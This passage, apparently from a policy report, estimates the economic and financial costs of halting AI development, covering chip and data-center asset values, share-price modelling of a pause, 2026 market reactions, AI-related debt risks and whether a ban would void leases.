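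Suppose a halt creates a glut that cuts earnings by 40%, to $4.54 billion a year. If the chips still last four years, their value also falls by 40%, to $14.4 billion, and the owner loses $9.6 billion.

But if the halt also stops better chips from arriving, and the existing chips' remaining life stretches to seven years, the multiplier rises to 4.87 and the chips are worth $22.1 billion. The loss is only about 8%, or $1.9 billion, because rent from the three extra years makes up for most of the lost rent, even though the owner has to wait for it.

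In a full shutdown, the owner can't earn anything from using the chips for large-scale AI. If the owner can sell them for 10% of their former value, the loss is $21.6 billion.

| Case | Yearly earnings | Years left | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $7.57 billion | 4 | $24.0 billion | none |
| Glut, same life | $4.54 billion | 4 | $14.4 billion | −$9.6 billion (40%) |
| Glut that ends after one year | $4.54 billion, then $7.57 billion | 4 | $21.2 billion | −$2.8 billion (11%) |
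| Glut, longer life | $4.54 billion | 7 | $22.1 billion | −$1.9 billion (8%) |
| Glut, longer life, 9% of chips fail each year | $4.54 billion at first, then falling | 7 | $19.9 billion | −$4.1 billion (17%) |
| Smaller glut (25%), longer life | $5.68 billion | 7 | $27.6 billion | +$3.6 billion (15%) |
| Full shutdown | none | 0 | $2.4 billion (resale) | −$21.6 billion (90%) |

A training cap would let better chips keep coming, so the more natural guess for it is the 40% loss, or the smaller one if the glut is brief. The cases where chips have a longer life apply to a construction freeze that covers chips. A freeze on data centers alone would extend chips' lives less, since owners could still put new chips into old buildings. Krueger's November plan to replace existing chips could even shorten their lives.

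The failure case assumes that nobody can repair or replace broken chips, and that the $24 billion figure already reflects the same failure rate over the first four years. Failures roughly double the percentage loss because they do the most damage in the later years, when the owner is counting on the extra earnings. A discount rate of 20%, which might suit a neocloud with expensive debt, has a similar effect, raising the loss from 8% to about 16%.

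The table shows only one case in which the chips gain value. If a construction freeze cut rents by only 25% but stretched the chips' life to seven years, they would be worth more than before. Their owner would have something that customers wanted and competitors could no longer build. With a 40% cut, the chips would need a remaining life of almost eight years to keep their full value, which is a long time for chips to remain useful. But if demand kept growing after construction stopped, rents might not stay low for long.

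The example's formula treats rents as constant, but they normally decline as a chip ages, so it probably understates what an owner would gain when newer chips stop arriving. It also slightly understates the loss from lower rents, because it applies the 40% cut to earnings after running costs. If rents fell by 40% and the electricity bill stayed the same, earnings would fall by about 42% with the H100 figures above.

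Most of the $9.6 billion would be a transfer from the owner to customers. If three-quarters of the campus was already running inference, the customers using that capacity would save $7.2 billion of what the owner lost, once their contracts allowed them to pay the new rent. The other $2.4 billion is the owner's loss on chips that moved from training to inference. Some of that would go to new customers, who would get computing for less than they were willing to pay. In a full shutdown, nobody would be able to use the chips, so nearly all of the $21.6 billion would be a real loss.

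### What owners could use for something else

Some parts of a data center other than its chips have other uses. Those uses matter a great deal in a full shutdown but little under a training cap, when most of the site can go on running AI models.

| Asset | Best use after a full shutdown | Ease of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance power lines | Carrying electricity to other customers | High |
| Power plants and gas turbines | Selling electricity to others, or moving smaller turbines | Fairly high |
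| Chip factories | Chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers | Fairly high, but at lower profit |
| Buildings | Ordinary cloud computing or storage | Moderate |
| Grid connections and local substations | Another large electricity user at the same site | Depends on location |
| AI chips and the fast networks between them | Some scientific computing, spare parts or scrap | Low |

American utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, partly to supply data centers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told the magazine that if many data centers closed, much of the local energy infrastructure would probably not be needed. He was more hopeful about power plants, which could serve other customers if demand was high enough, and about long-distance lines, which are useful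 in many scenarios.

A grid connection can be valuable or nearly worthless depending on where it is. A hyperscaler may wait years for a new one, so a factory that needs a lot of electricity might take over an existing site. But a gigawatt is more than most factories can use, and a campus in a remote area might never find another tenant. Gas turbines are easier to move. Several AI companies have installed dozens of them beside their data centers, and an owner could sell the smaller ones to a utility or an industrial company elsewhere. If many owners sold at once, the price would drop.

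The data centers could house ordinary computing, though their owners have paid for far more power and cooling capacity than ordinary servers need. Services like email and web hosting don't need several more gigawatts of data centers, so some buildings would probably stay empty for a long time unless a government bought them.

Chip factories have more options, because the most advanced production lines also make processors for phones and personal computers, and memory factories can make ordinary memory as well as the special kind that AI chips use. SemiAnalysis reports that AI demand has driven up memory prices, which suggests other buyers would buy more memory if it got cheaper. The factories would still earn less, because AI companies pay more than anyone else. The packaging lines that join AI chips to their memory have fewer other customers and would fare worse.

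The chips would keep the least value. Under a full shutdown they might also be hard to sell legally, since a buyer could use them to train or run a forbidden model. A government enforcing the ban might prefer to destroy them. In that case the 10% resale value in the illustration would disappear, and the loss would be the full $24 billion.

### The fiber left over from the dot-com boom

The usual historical comparison is the fiber-optic cable that telephone and internet companies laid in the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to build networks because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. When the boom ended in 2001, only a few percent of the long-distance fiber in the United States was carrying data, and the industry called the rest "dark fiber".

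Global Crossing, which built a network across several continents and under the oceans, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Less than two years later, Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million, which valued all of its shares at about $400 million. In 2011, Level 3, another network company, agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3 billion including debt, long after the original shareholders had lost their entire investment.

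Others bought fiber just as cheaply. In 2004 the Indian company VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost Tyco, an industrial conglomerate, more than $2 billion. Buyers like VSNL could charge less for data transmission than the original builders ever could have. Internet businesses and their users, who had not paid for the construction, benefited for years. Much of the builders' loss was therefore a gain for others.

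Idle AI chips may not produce the same result as fiber because they are harder to keep useful. A cable in the ground lasts for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity many times over by changing the equipment at each end. Such upgrades were one reason for the glut, because each fiber could suddenly carry much more traffic, but they also kept the old cables useful. Engineers can't upgrade an old chip this way, although better software can improve its performance somewhat. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Kshirsagar's argument that cheap three-year-old chips would not let newcomers challenge the biggest technology companies, which can afford the latest hardware.

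His argument assumes that newer hardware is always available. That would not be true after a construction freeze, when a three-year-old chip could be close to the best anyone had. Idle chips would then hold their value a little more like dark fiber, at least until they broke. Under a training cap, his argument holds. A chip left unused for three years would lose most of its value, so owners would have a strong reason to rent it out immediately at whatever price they could get.

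The buildings, power lines and grid connections are more like fiber than the chips are. They last long enough for demand to catch up, and a buyer who got them cheaply after a bankruptcy could make money at rents too low to have kept the first owner solvent.

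## What share prices would lose

After a halt, the fall in share prices could be many times larger than the loss on chips and buildings, because a share is a claim on all the profits a company will ever make. If investors expect a company's profits to grow at a steady rate forever, its shares are worth roughly:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A company that will earn $10 billion next year is worth $250 billion if investors require a return of 9% a year and expect 5% growth. If a halt lowers expected growth to 4%, the company is worth $200 billion. Its shares have lost a fifth of their value, although its equipment still works and next year's profit hasn't changed.

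### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a pause in AI development would affect share prices. He had about a third of his wealth in the memory-chip maker Micron and was gradually selling some of his AI shares, partly because he thought a debate about a pause could hurt them within a year.

In his scenario, an international agency sharply limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limit applies to data centers above a size that roughly corresponds to the best AI of 2026, so the scenario is closest to a training cap. He assumes that spending on training falls by 90% and that AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed. Some of the computing power this frees goes to inference. After the pause, regulators let AI progress at half the speed it otherwise would have.

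The losses also depend on what would have happened without a pause. McCluskey assumes economic growth would have risen gradually to 30% a year by 2040, more than ten times the usual rate in rich countries. He presents this as what investors would forecast in 2028, after a year in which AI had surprised them, rather than as his own best guess.

In the model, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% a year later.

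| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Fall at once | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| AI labs | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| All other companies | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% ($20.0 trillion) | 17.6% ($12.7 trillion) |

Share prices recover over a third of the initial loss after a year. McCluskey expects investors to overreact briefly, partly because people who borrowed to buy shares face margin calls (demands for more cash) that can force them to sell. More than half of the recovery is at companies that have little to do with AI.

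Lower interest rates would also help those companies recover. McCluskey predicts rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, because a booming AI industry would compete for capital. A company that earns a steady $1 billion a year is worth about $14 billion if investors require a 7% return, but only about $9 billion at 11%. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, Ma (2026) reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics also thinks a slower build-out would relieve some pressure on long-term rates.

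The table's total mistakenly counts the AI labs as part of the S&P 500. The index includes only publicly traded companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when McCluskey wrote. Without the labs, the immediate fall is 26%. Including them may become correct before 2028, because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. A more lasting problem is that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own stakes in the labs, so the total counts part of the labs' loss again in those companies' share prices.

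The model's output also gives an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion. This can't be right, because it is more than 11 times the value of the whole index, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The figure is almost exactly 7.5 times McCluskey's estimate of the present value of lost AI revenue, $111.93 trillion. His code apparently multiplies the lost revenue by 7.5, much as an analyst might value a company at 7.5 times its yearly sales. But the $111.93 trillion already includes the lost revenue for every year to 2040, so multiplying it counts the same money repeatedly. The 27.8% doesn't seem to depend on this mistake, since the losses in the table add up to $20 trillion without it.

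### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

McCluskey reran the model with different assumptions. The figures below are the immediate fall in the S&P 500.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| How fast computing power could grow | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
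| How strict the rules are after the pause | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

A pause four times as long adds only about two percentage points to the loss, because most of the lost revenue in the model comes long after the pause. Without a pause, yearly AI revenue grows from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040, which is more than the world economy produces today. With a two-year pause, it reaches $26 trillion in 2040. Only 0.3% of the total gap between the two forecasts arises during the pause, while about 70% arises from 2038 to 2040. Even if later revenue is discounted by 20% a year, the pause years account for less than 2% of the lost revenue.

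In McCluskey's model, shareholders lose mainly because AI progress never returns to full speed. Shortening the pause from two years to one reduces the fall by 0.3 points. Having AI advance at three-quarters of full speed after the pause, instead of half, reduces it by 3.3 points. If he is roughly right, a government that wanted to limit the damage to share prices should worry less about the length of a pause than about what investors expect to follow it. He didn't model a halt lasting decades, which the MIRI draft would allow. Such a halt would presumably hurt AI shares more than any scenario in the table.

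The assumptions that matter most are how central AI is to growth and how much of AI's value depends on new training. The index falls 18.9% with both at their lowest settings and 35.9% with both at their highest. Some evidence supports a lower setting for the value that depends on new training. MacCarthy and Klaus report that customers' spending on Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, leveled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. If most customers are content with cheaper models, a ban on training better ones would cost less in the near term. But many of those cheaper models were new in 2026, and customers might not have been content with older ones.

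McCluskey's revenue forecast is not especially high for the next few years. His $3.84 trillion for 2030 is a little below the $4.4 trillion that Gartner appears to expect. He forecasts extraordinary growth in the 2030s, when most of the lost revenue would arise, but nobody has good evidence about that decade.

### How much of the fall would be a cost

In the model, a pause hardly reduces AI companies' existing revenue. Revenue falls by 2% in 2028, and in 2029 it is about 30% higher than before the pause. Shareholders lose trillions of dollars because revenue grows more slowly than they had hoped.

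By the earlier rough estimate, AI assets would have a recorded value of about $2 trillion at the end of 2027. If a pause made them all worthless, that would explain about a sixth of the $12.5 trillion in market value that AI companies would still be missing after a year. The share would be smaller under a training cap, because the assets would keep much of their value. It could be larger if equipment would have earned more than its recorded value, but most of the fall must still come from losing the profit that investors expected from future models and data centers.

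That profit is a forgone benefit, not a direct cost of a halt. Some of it would not have benefited the world as a whole. Part of Nvidia's expected profit is what its customers would have paid above the cost of making the chips. Part of the labs' expected profit would have come from replacing employees, whose wages would have gone to the labs and their customers instead.

One reader commented that McCluskey's analysis seems to conflate the market with the economy. The reader argued that investors who leave AI shares put their money into the next-best companies, and that any long-term harm would come through lower productivity. The criticism about conflation is fair. McCluskey introduces his results as the "near-term economic effects" of a pause, but most of them are share prices, and factories and offices can produce just as much the day after a crash as the day before. The argument about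 moving money is weaker, because every seller of AI shares needs a buyer, and other shares may not rise by as much as AI shares fall. Falling share prices can also harm the economy if households then spend less or lenders panic.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

Investors have never faced an actual pause. The nearest thing to a test began on Saturday, September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow down so that safety measures can catch up. He proposed that independent auditors oversee the labs' safety work and that the labs be free to cooperate on safety standards. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

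When trading resumed on Monday, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, closed 5.86% lower, its worst day since July 1. All 30 fell, and the chip industry and its suppliers lost over $500 billion in market value, according to 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026). Nvidia closed down 3.4%, Intel 5.6% and Marvell 7.3%, according to 정's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (2026).

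The companies that buy the chips did much better. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%. At the close, the market sector that includes Alphabet and Meta was up 2.8%, so their gains probably lasted. The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

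There was other bad news that day. Saudi Arabia had shut an important pipeline, and oil rose to more than $105 a barrel. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt passed 5% for the first time since October 2023. Traders put the chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week at around 90%. But oil and interest rates affect nearly every company, and the overall market barely moved. Even if chip shares normally swing twice as much as the market, the general news would explain a fall of only about 1%. The slowdown call is the most likely reason for most of the rest.

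Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation for the split. If AI keeps improving quickly, the hyperscalers have to keep building. If it slows down, they can stop and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending falls, so they would have much more cash. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow. Nvidia and CoreWeave would lose, because other companies' spending is their income.

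Alphabet's spending shows how large the effect could be. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, about $9 billion more than its business brought in. If it had spent half as much, it would have had almost $17 billion left over. Shareholders would gain from this only if the canceled data centers would have earned less than they cost, or if Alphabet's rivals stopped building too. MacCarthy and Klaus describe the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company has to spend because the others do. Hyperscalers may face a similar problem, since one that stopped alone could lose customers to its rivals. A halt that bound them all would let each keep its market position while spending less.

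Alphabet's shareholders later gave this view some support. On October 29, after the company reported negative cash flow and announced plans to keep spending heavily, its shares fell about 12%, which Ma calls their worst day on record. Investors who dislike building on this scale might well bid the shares up if the company stopped.

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, didn't think spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down at all. The research firm Bernstein also said that slower AI development need not mean less investment in computing. These are good arguments about a voluntary slowdown by a few labs, but they are much weaker when applied to a treaty that includes China and covers every developer. Luria himself doubted that the slowdown was real, because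 no lab had announced that it would stop training.

The September reaction fits McCluskey's model for chipmakers but not for hyperscalers. If investors thought a real pause would cut chip shares by 56%, news that made such a pause ten percentage points more likely would explain a fall of almost 6%. By the same arithmetic, McCluskey's estimate of a 34% loss for hyperscalers implies a fall of about 3.4%, but three of the four biggest rose. Investors may have been thinking of a mild slowdown, in which hyperscalers save money and keep all their customers. A binding pause could hurt them more, especially those like Oracle that are building data centers for a lab. Still, the 34% estimate looks too high if McCluskey counts little of the money hyperscalers would no longer have to spend.

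The wider market recovered quickly. By September 24, the S&P 500 had closed at 7,704, about 0.6% above its level before Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/24/2026* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was up 2.3% over the same period. Chip shares evidently gained too. When they fell again on October 15, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) described the fall as erasing nearly a month of gains. The recovery is weak evidence of how investors would react to a law, because none followed the essay and investors may have come to share Luria's doubts.

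### The fall of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, American shares lost roughly $3 trillion. The S&P 500 closed down 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains*, 2026). Chip shares again fell furthest. During the day, the semiconductor index was down as much as 11%, and Micron and the chip designer AMD each lost roughly 15% (Gioino, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, 2026).

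| Date | S&P 500 at close | Main news |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 7,657 | Last close before Amodei's essay |
| September 14 | 7,620 | First trading day after it |
| October | about 7,820 | Record high |
| November 3 | about 7,570 | Election day |
| November 4 | 7,689 | Shares rise after the results |
| November 5 | about 7,350 | AI shares plunge |
| November 19 | 7,176 | Sixth fall in a row |
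| December 4 | 7,297 | Worries about OpenAI's revenue |

One explanation for the fall was that investors expected the new Democratic majority to regulate AI and states to block data centers. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, linked the fall to the election, as did President Trump on social media. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history, arguing that investors had already begun to doubt that AI revenue would ever match the spending. In mid-October, soon after Gartner's warning about write-downs, CoreWeave's shares fell 17%. On October 22, the Nasdaq lost 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Alphabet's record fall came a week later, still before the election.

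The timing doesn't settle the dispute. Investors knew most of the results by Wednesday, November 4, and the S&P 500 rose 1.6% that day. If they had mainly feared regulation, the big fall should have come then. But shares in the companies most exposed to limits on construction did fall that day. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, lost 13%. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave also fell sharply, while some of the biggest technology companies rose. As in September, investors sold shares in the suppliers and kept those in the buyers.

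On Thursday, the biggest technology companies fell too. Fear of construction limits doesn't easily explain this if Luria is right that hyperscalers gain when they build less. Doubt about AI revenue explains it better, because it threatens the companies that own data centers as well as those that supply them. Forced selling could also have pulled down good shares along with bad ones. The chip companies Qualcomm and Arm each lost about 11% after weak results. The election probably explains much of Wednesday's fall in data center suppliers, but much less of Thursday's $3 trillion loss.

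The two fears can also make each other worse. A company whose share price depends on ten more years of fast growth is vulnerable to anything that might interrupt that growth, whether a regulator or a lack of customers. After weeks of worry about revenue, investors may have reacted to the election more strongly than they would have in the summer.

Even if regulation had caused the whole 4.4% fall, the fall would be a poor guide to what a training cap would do. Voters and state politicians were trying to stop data centers near them, not to limit training, and Oxford Economics thought a nationwide pause on new data centers unlikely. The fall was about a sixth of McCluskey's estimate of 27.8%, but it can't be used to test that estimate because nobody knows how much more likely investors thought a halt had become.

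Shares kept falling after the initial shock of the election. On November 19, the S&P 500 closed 8.2% below its October record, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), which attributes the losses to worries that the AI boom may be over. More than 90% of the companies in the index fell that day. On November 5, four of its 11 sectors were up during trading, including makers of everyday household goods. Moving money out of AI shares can support other companies for a while, as McCluskey's critic suggested, but by November 19 investors were selling almost everything. Shares recovered some ground the following week, but the index was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

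The next big fall, on December 4, had little to do with AI regulation. The Nasdaq lost 2.4% after reports that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% less than its own target for the quarter. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Nvidia lost 7.8%, partly because of a report that it would miss a deadline for its accounts.

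These falls matter for any estimate of what a halt would cost shareholders. McCluskey assumes that share prices just before a pause would be reasonable if no pause were coming. If disappointing revenue has already led investors to mark AI shares down by 2028, a pause would destroy less value. Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic cut the valuation it was seeking by a quarter to a third, from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, although no government had halted its training.

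## Whether the losses could cause a financial crisis

When share prices fall, shareholders get poorer, but no company has defaulted on a debt to them. An AI company that borrows owes its lenders a fixed sum, and if it can't pay, those lenders lose money that they may owe to someone else.

Debt can also force investors to sell when prices fall, while a fund without debt could wait. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI shares and bonds and borrowed $80 million to buy them. If prices fall 10%, the holdings are worth $90 million and the fund's own money has halved, from $20 million to $10 million. It used to hold $5 of assets for every dollar of its own, and now it holds $9. To get back to $5, it has to sell $40 million of its holdings and use the proceeds to repay debt. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and more funds have to sell.

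Until recently, the biggest builders of data centers, known as hyperscalers, borrowed little. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in February 2026 that they seemed to have funded a large part of the first $500-600 billion of AI investment from past profits. They have since borrowed heavily, often in ways that keep the debt off their own balance sheets.

### One data center's debts

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes one example, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. The campus will draw about two gigawatts and cost around $30 billion, which presumably covers the buildings and power equipment but not the chips. Meta sold 80% of the project for about $2.5 billion to Blue Owl, a private credit firm (one that lends investors' money, much as a bank lends deposits). Their joint company, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds in October 2025.

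Beignet is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own this project. If it goes bankrupt, its lenders generally can't claim its owners' other property. It is also much deeper in debt than an ordinary company. Debt paid for about 90% of the campus, while Meta's debt ratio was 25% at the end of 2025.

Lenders accepted this because of Meta's commitments as the only tenant. Meta has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049. At each renewal, it can give up part or all of the campus. The owner then puts that part up for sale, and if the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. With this promise, called a residual value guarantee, the bonds received an A+ from the rating agency Standard & Poor's, only one notch below Meta's own rating.

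The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. That adds more than $5 billion in interest over their life, which Meta will pay through higher rent. In return, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears as a debt on Meta's balance sheet, although Meta is certain to owe one or the other. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calls such deals "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Private credit funds and other large investors hold the debt, and banks provide credit lines to the special-purpose vehicles.

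Suppose a training cap takes effect in 2030. Meta can still run models at Hyperion, and it owes rent until 2033 in any case. If it has no use for the campus after that, it can leave. If the guaranteed minimum is $25 billion and the campus sells for $15 billion, Meta has to pay the $10 billion difference. The bondholders get their money back, though Blue Owl's investors could lose their stake. Meta can afford this, since it spends more than three times as much on capital projects in a quarter.

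Other data centers have financially weaker tenants. If an AI lab stops paying a neocloud, the neocloud may stop paying the developer that owns the building, and the developer may then default on its loans. Van Nieuwerburgh also points out that hyperscalers own some data centers and rent others. If they needed less computing, they might move work from the rented sites to their own, so lenders to the rented sites would be among the first to lose money.

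Unfinished sites are a bigger problem for banks. In April, the IMF described banks as a bridge between temporary construction loans and more permanent investors. The debt can move to those investors through securitization, which turns loans or rents into bonds. Companies have issued only $46 billion of such bonds for data centers since 2018, though the IMF cites an expected $150 billion by 2028. If a freeze stopped construction halfway, banks would still hold loans they had meant to pass on, secured by buildings that earned no rent.

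### Loans secured by chips

Smaller companies often borrow against their chips. A chipmaker can help by guaranteeing what the chips will be worth if the borrower defaults and the lender has to sell them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The lender's loss is then:

lender's loss = debt − the higher of sale price and guaranteed value

In a hypothetical case, a neocloud owes $7 billion on chips worth $10 billion, and the chipmaker has guaranteed a value of $5 billion. The table shows what happens if a halt makes the neocloud default.

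| Case | Sale price | Chipmaker pays | Lender loses | Lender loses if chipmaker can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap, chips lose 40% | $6 billion | nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Training cap, many lenders selling at once | $3 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Full shutdown, chips lose 90% | $1 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |

The guarantee limits the lender's loss to $2 billion, however far prices fall, as long as the chipmaker can pay. But a halt would trigger the guarantee just as the chipmaker's own orders were collapsing. Nvidia could probably cover a few such payments easily, but paying on most of its guarantees in the same year would be much harder, especially under a construction freeze or a full shutdown.

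### What the Federal Reserve found

In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, looked closely for the first time at how companies are paying for the AI build-out. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures.

| What the Fed counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, by October | over $680 billion |
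| Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding | over $1.1 trillion |
| Leases that seven large companies have signed but that have not begun | over $1 trillion |
| The same companies' take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | over $2 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | close to $1 trillion |

"Public debt" here means bonds that companies sell on open markets. The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The $680 billion is about five times what companies issued for advanced computing in all of 2023. This kind of borrowing rose from less than 6% of the debt issued by creditworthy nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Anyone who holds a broad fund of American corporate bonds now probably owns a good deal of AI debt.

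Adding up the table would count some money more than once. Beignet, for example, will repay its $27 billion of bonds out of Meta's rent, so a total that included both would be too high.

The Fed also cautions that the leases, contracts and guarantees are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. A company that must pay $1 billion a year for 20 years has promised $20 billion, but at a discount rate of 7% that promise is worth less than $11 billion today. The company also gets something in return, such as electricity or the use of a building. A guarantee costs nothing unless the asset's value falls below the agreed minimum. In a speech on November 16, Fed governor Michael Barr called the total of over $3 trillion the "potential maximum nominal value" of these obligations. In ordinary times, the companies would never have to pay anything close to the maximum on their guarantees,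 but a halt is one of the few events that could make many of them come due at once.

The figure for the banks is also broad, because it includes lending to utilities and large technology companies, which are unlikely to default, as well as to developers and private credit funds. High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders hold most of the riskier debt.

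Barr's main concern was that these deals are so complex that "it is hard to know where risk resides," which can make a selloff worse. After a halt, investors who couldn't tell which insurer or fund had lent to a failing neocloud might pull their money out of all of them. Quartz (2026) reports a related BIS warning that companies may have pledged the same asset as security for several loans. Two lenders would then find they had a claim on the same chips.

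The Fed also reported a survey of only 23 people at banks, funds and other firms, in which 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), their worries included cyberattacks as well as complex financing and disappointing AI profits. The survey shows growing unease but provides little evidence about how likely a crisis is, and even less about what a halt would do.

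### Circular financing

Some AI funding is circular. A chipmaker invests in a lab, the lab promises to rent computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company borrows against that promise to buy the chipmaker's chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarizes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals combined about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

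If the lab gets into trouble, the chipmaker expects less revenue and its stake in the lab falls in value. The debt also becomes riskier, because the lab's promised payments were supposed to repay it. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) quotes Wu as calling this a "triple whammy".

A training cap would disrupt this circular financing at its weakest point. Labs could keep selling their existing models, but many of their contracts for computing power assume rapid growth will continue. Labs have covered the gap between income and spending with investors' money, which would become harder to raise. Barr said that these companies eventually need paying customers to replace the money from their suppliers (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). A halt might force them to make that change within months.

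Most of the suppliers would survive even if these investments became worthless. Barr put the stakes of hyperscalers and chipmakers in labs and cloud start-ups at over $100 billion, a fairly small part of their balance sheets. (The IMF's $300 billion presumably includes other investors or money promised but not yet paid.) The suppliers' customers would find it much harder to survive without new investment.

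### Whether a ban would cancel the contracts

A hyperscaler's promise to pay rent protects the lenders to a data center's developer only if the promise remains enforceable after the halt. The hyperscaler might argue that it owes nothing for a data center it can no longer legally use as planned. If courts agreed, the loss would pass from the hyperscaler to the developer and its lenders.

Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from its duties after certain events outside its control, often including government orders. But these clauses commonly still require a tenant to pay rent. Courts can also release a party if a new law makes its duties illegal or destroys the whole purpose of the contract. Paying rent would remain legal under any of the halts, so a tenant would usually have to argue that the halt had destroyed the whole purpose of its lease.

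American courts heard similar arguments during the Second World War. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a car dealer had leased a site in California to sell new cars before the government severely restricted their sale. He moved out and stopped paying rent. The California Supreme Court ruled that he still owed it, because he could legally sell some cars and the landlord had offered to let him use the site for other things. The same year, in *20th Century Lites v. Goodman*, a lower California court let a business stop paying for its rented neon signs after the government banned lighting them at night.

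A training cap is more like the car dealer's case, because the data center could still run models, so the tenant would probably have to keep paying rent. A full shutdown is more like the neon sign case, particularly if the lease allows only AI computing. A tenant might also get partial relief. In 2020, when Illinois banned indoor dining during the pandemic, a bankruptcy judge in Chicago ruled that a restaurant's force majeure clause excused most of its rent, but that it still owed at least 25% of the rent because it could use its kitchen for takeout. A lab renting a cluster built for training might seek a similar reduction, though New York law, which governs many large financial contracts, tends to be stricter with tenants.

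If a construction freeze barred a developer from finishing a building, the tenant generally wouldn't have to start paying rent on it. The trillion dollars of leases that have not begun would therefore be the easiest for hyperscalers to escape. But the developer would still owe the bank its construction loan, unless the hyperscaler had separately promised to cover it.

Residual value guarantees should be harder to escape, since they exist to cover a fall in value. But Meta's guarantee applies when Meta chooses not to renew its lease. If a court ended the lease early because of a ban, the contract's wording would determine whether Meta still owed anything. If Meta owed nothing, Beignet's bonds would be worth only what the campus could earn or be sold for, despite their A+ rating. A full shutdown could make a lot of apparently safe debt risky in this way.

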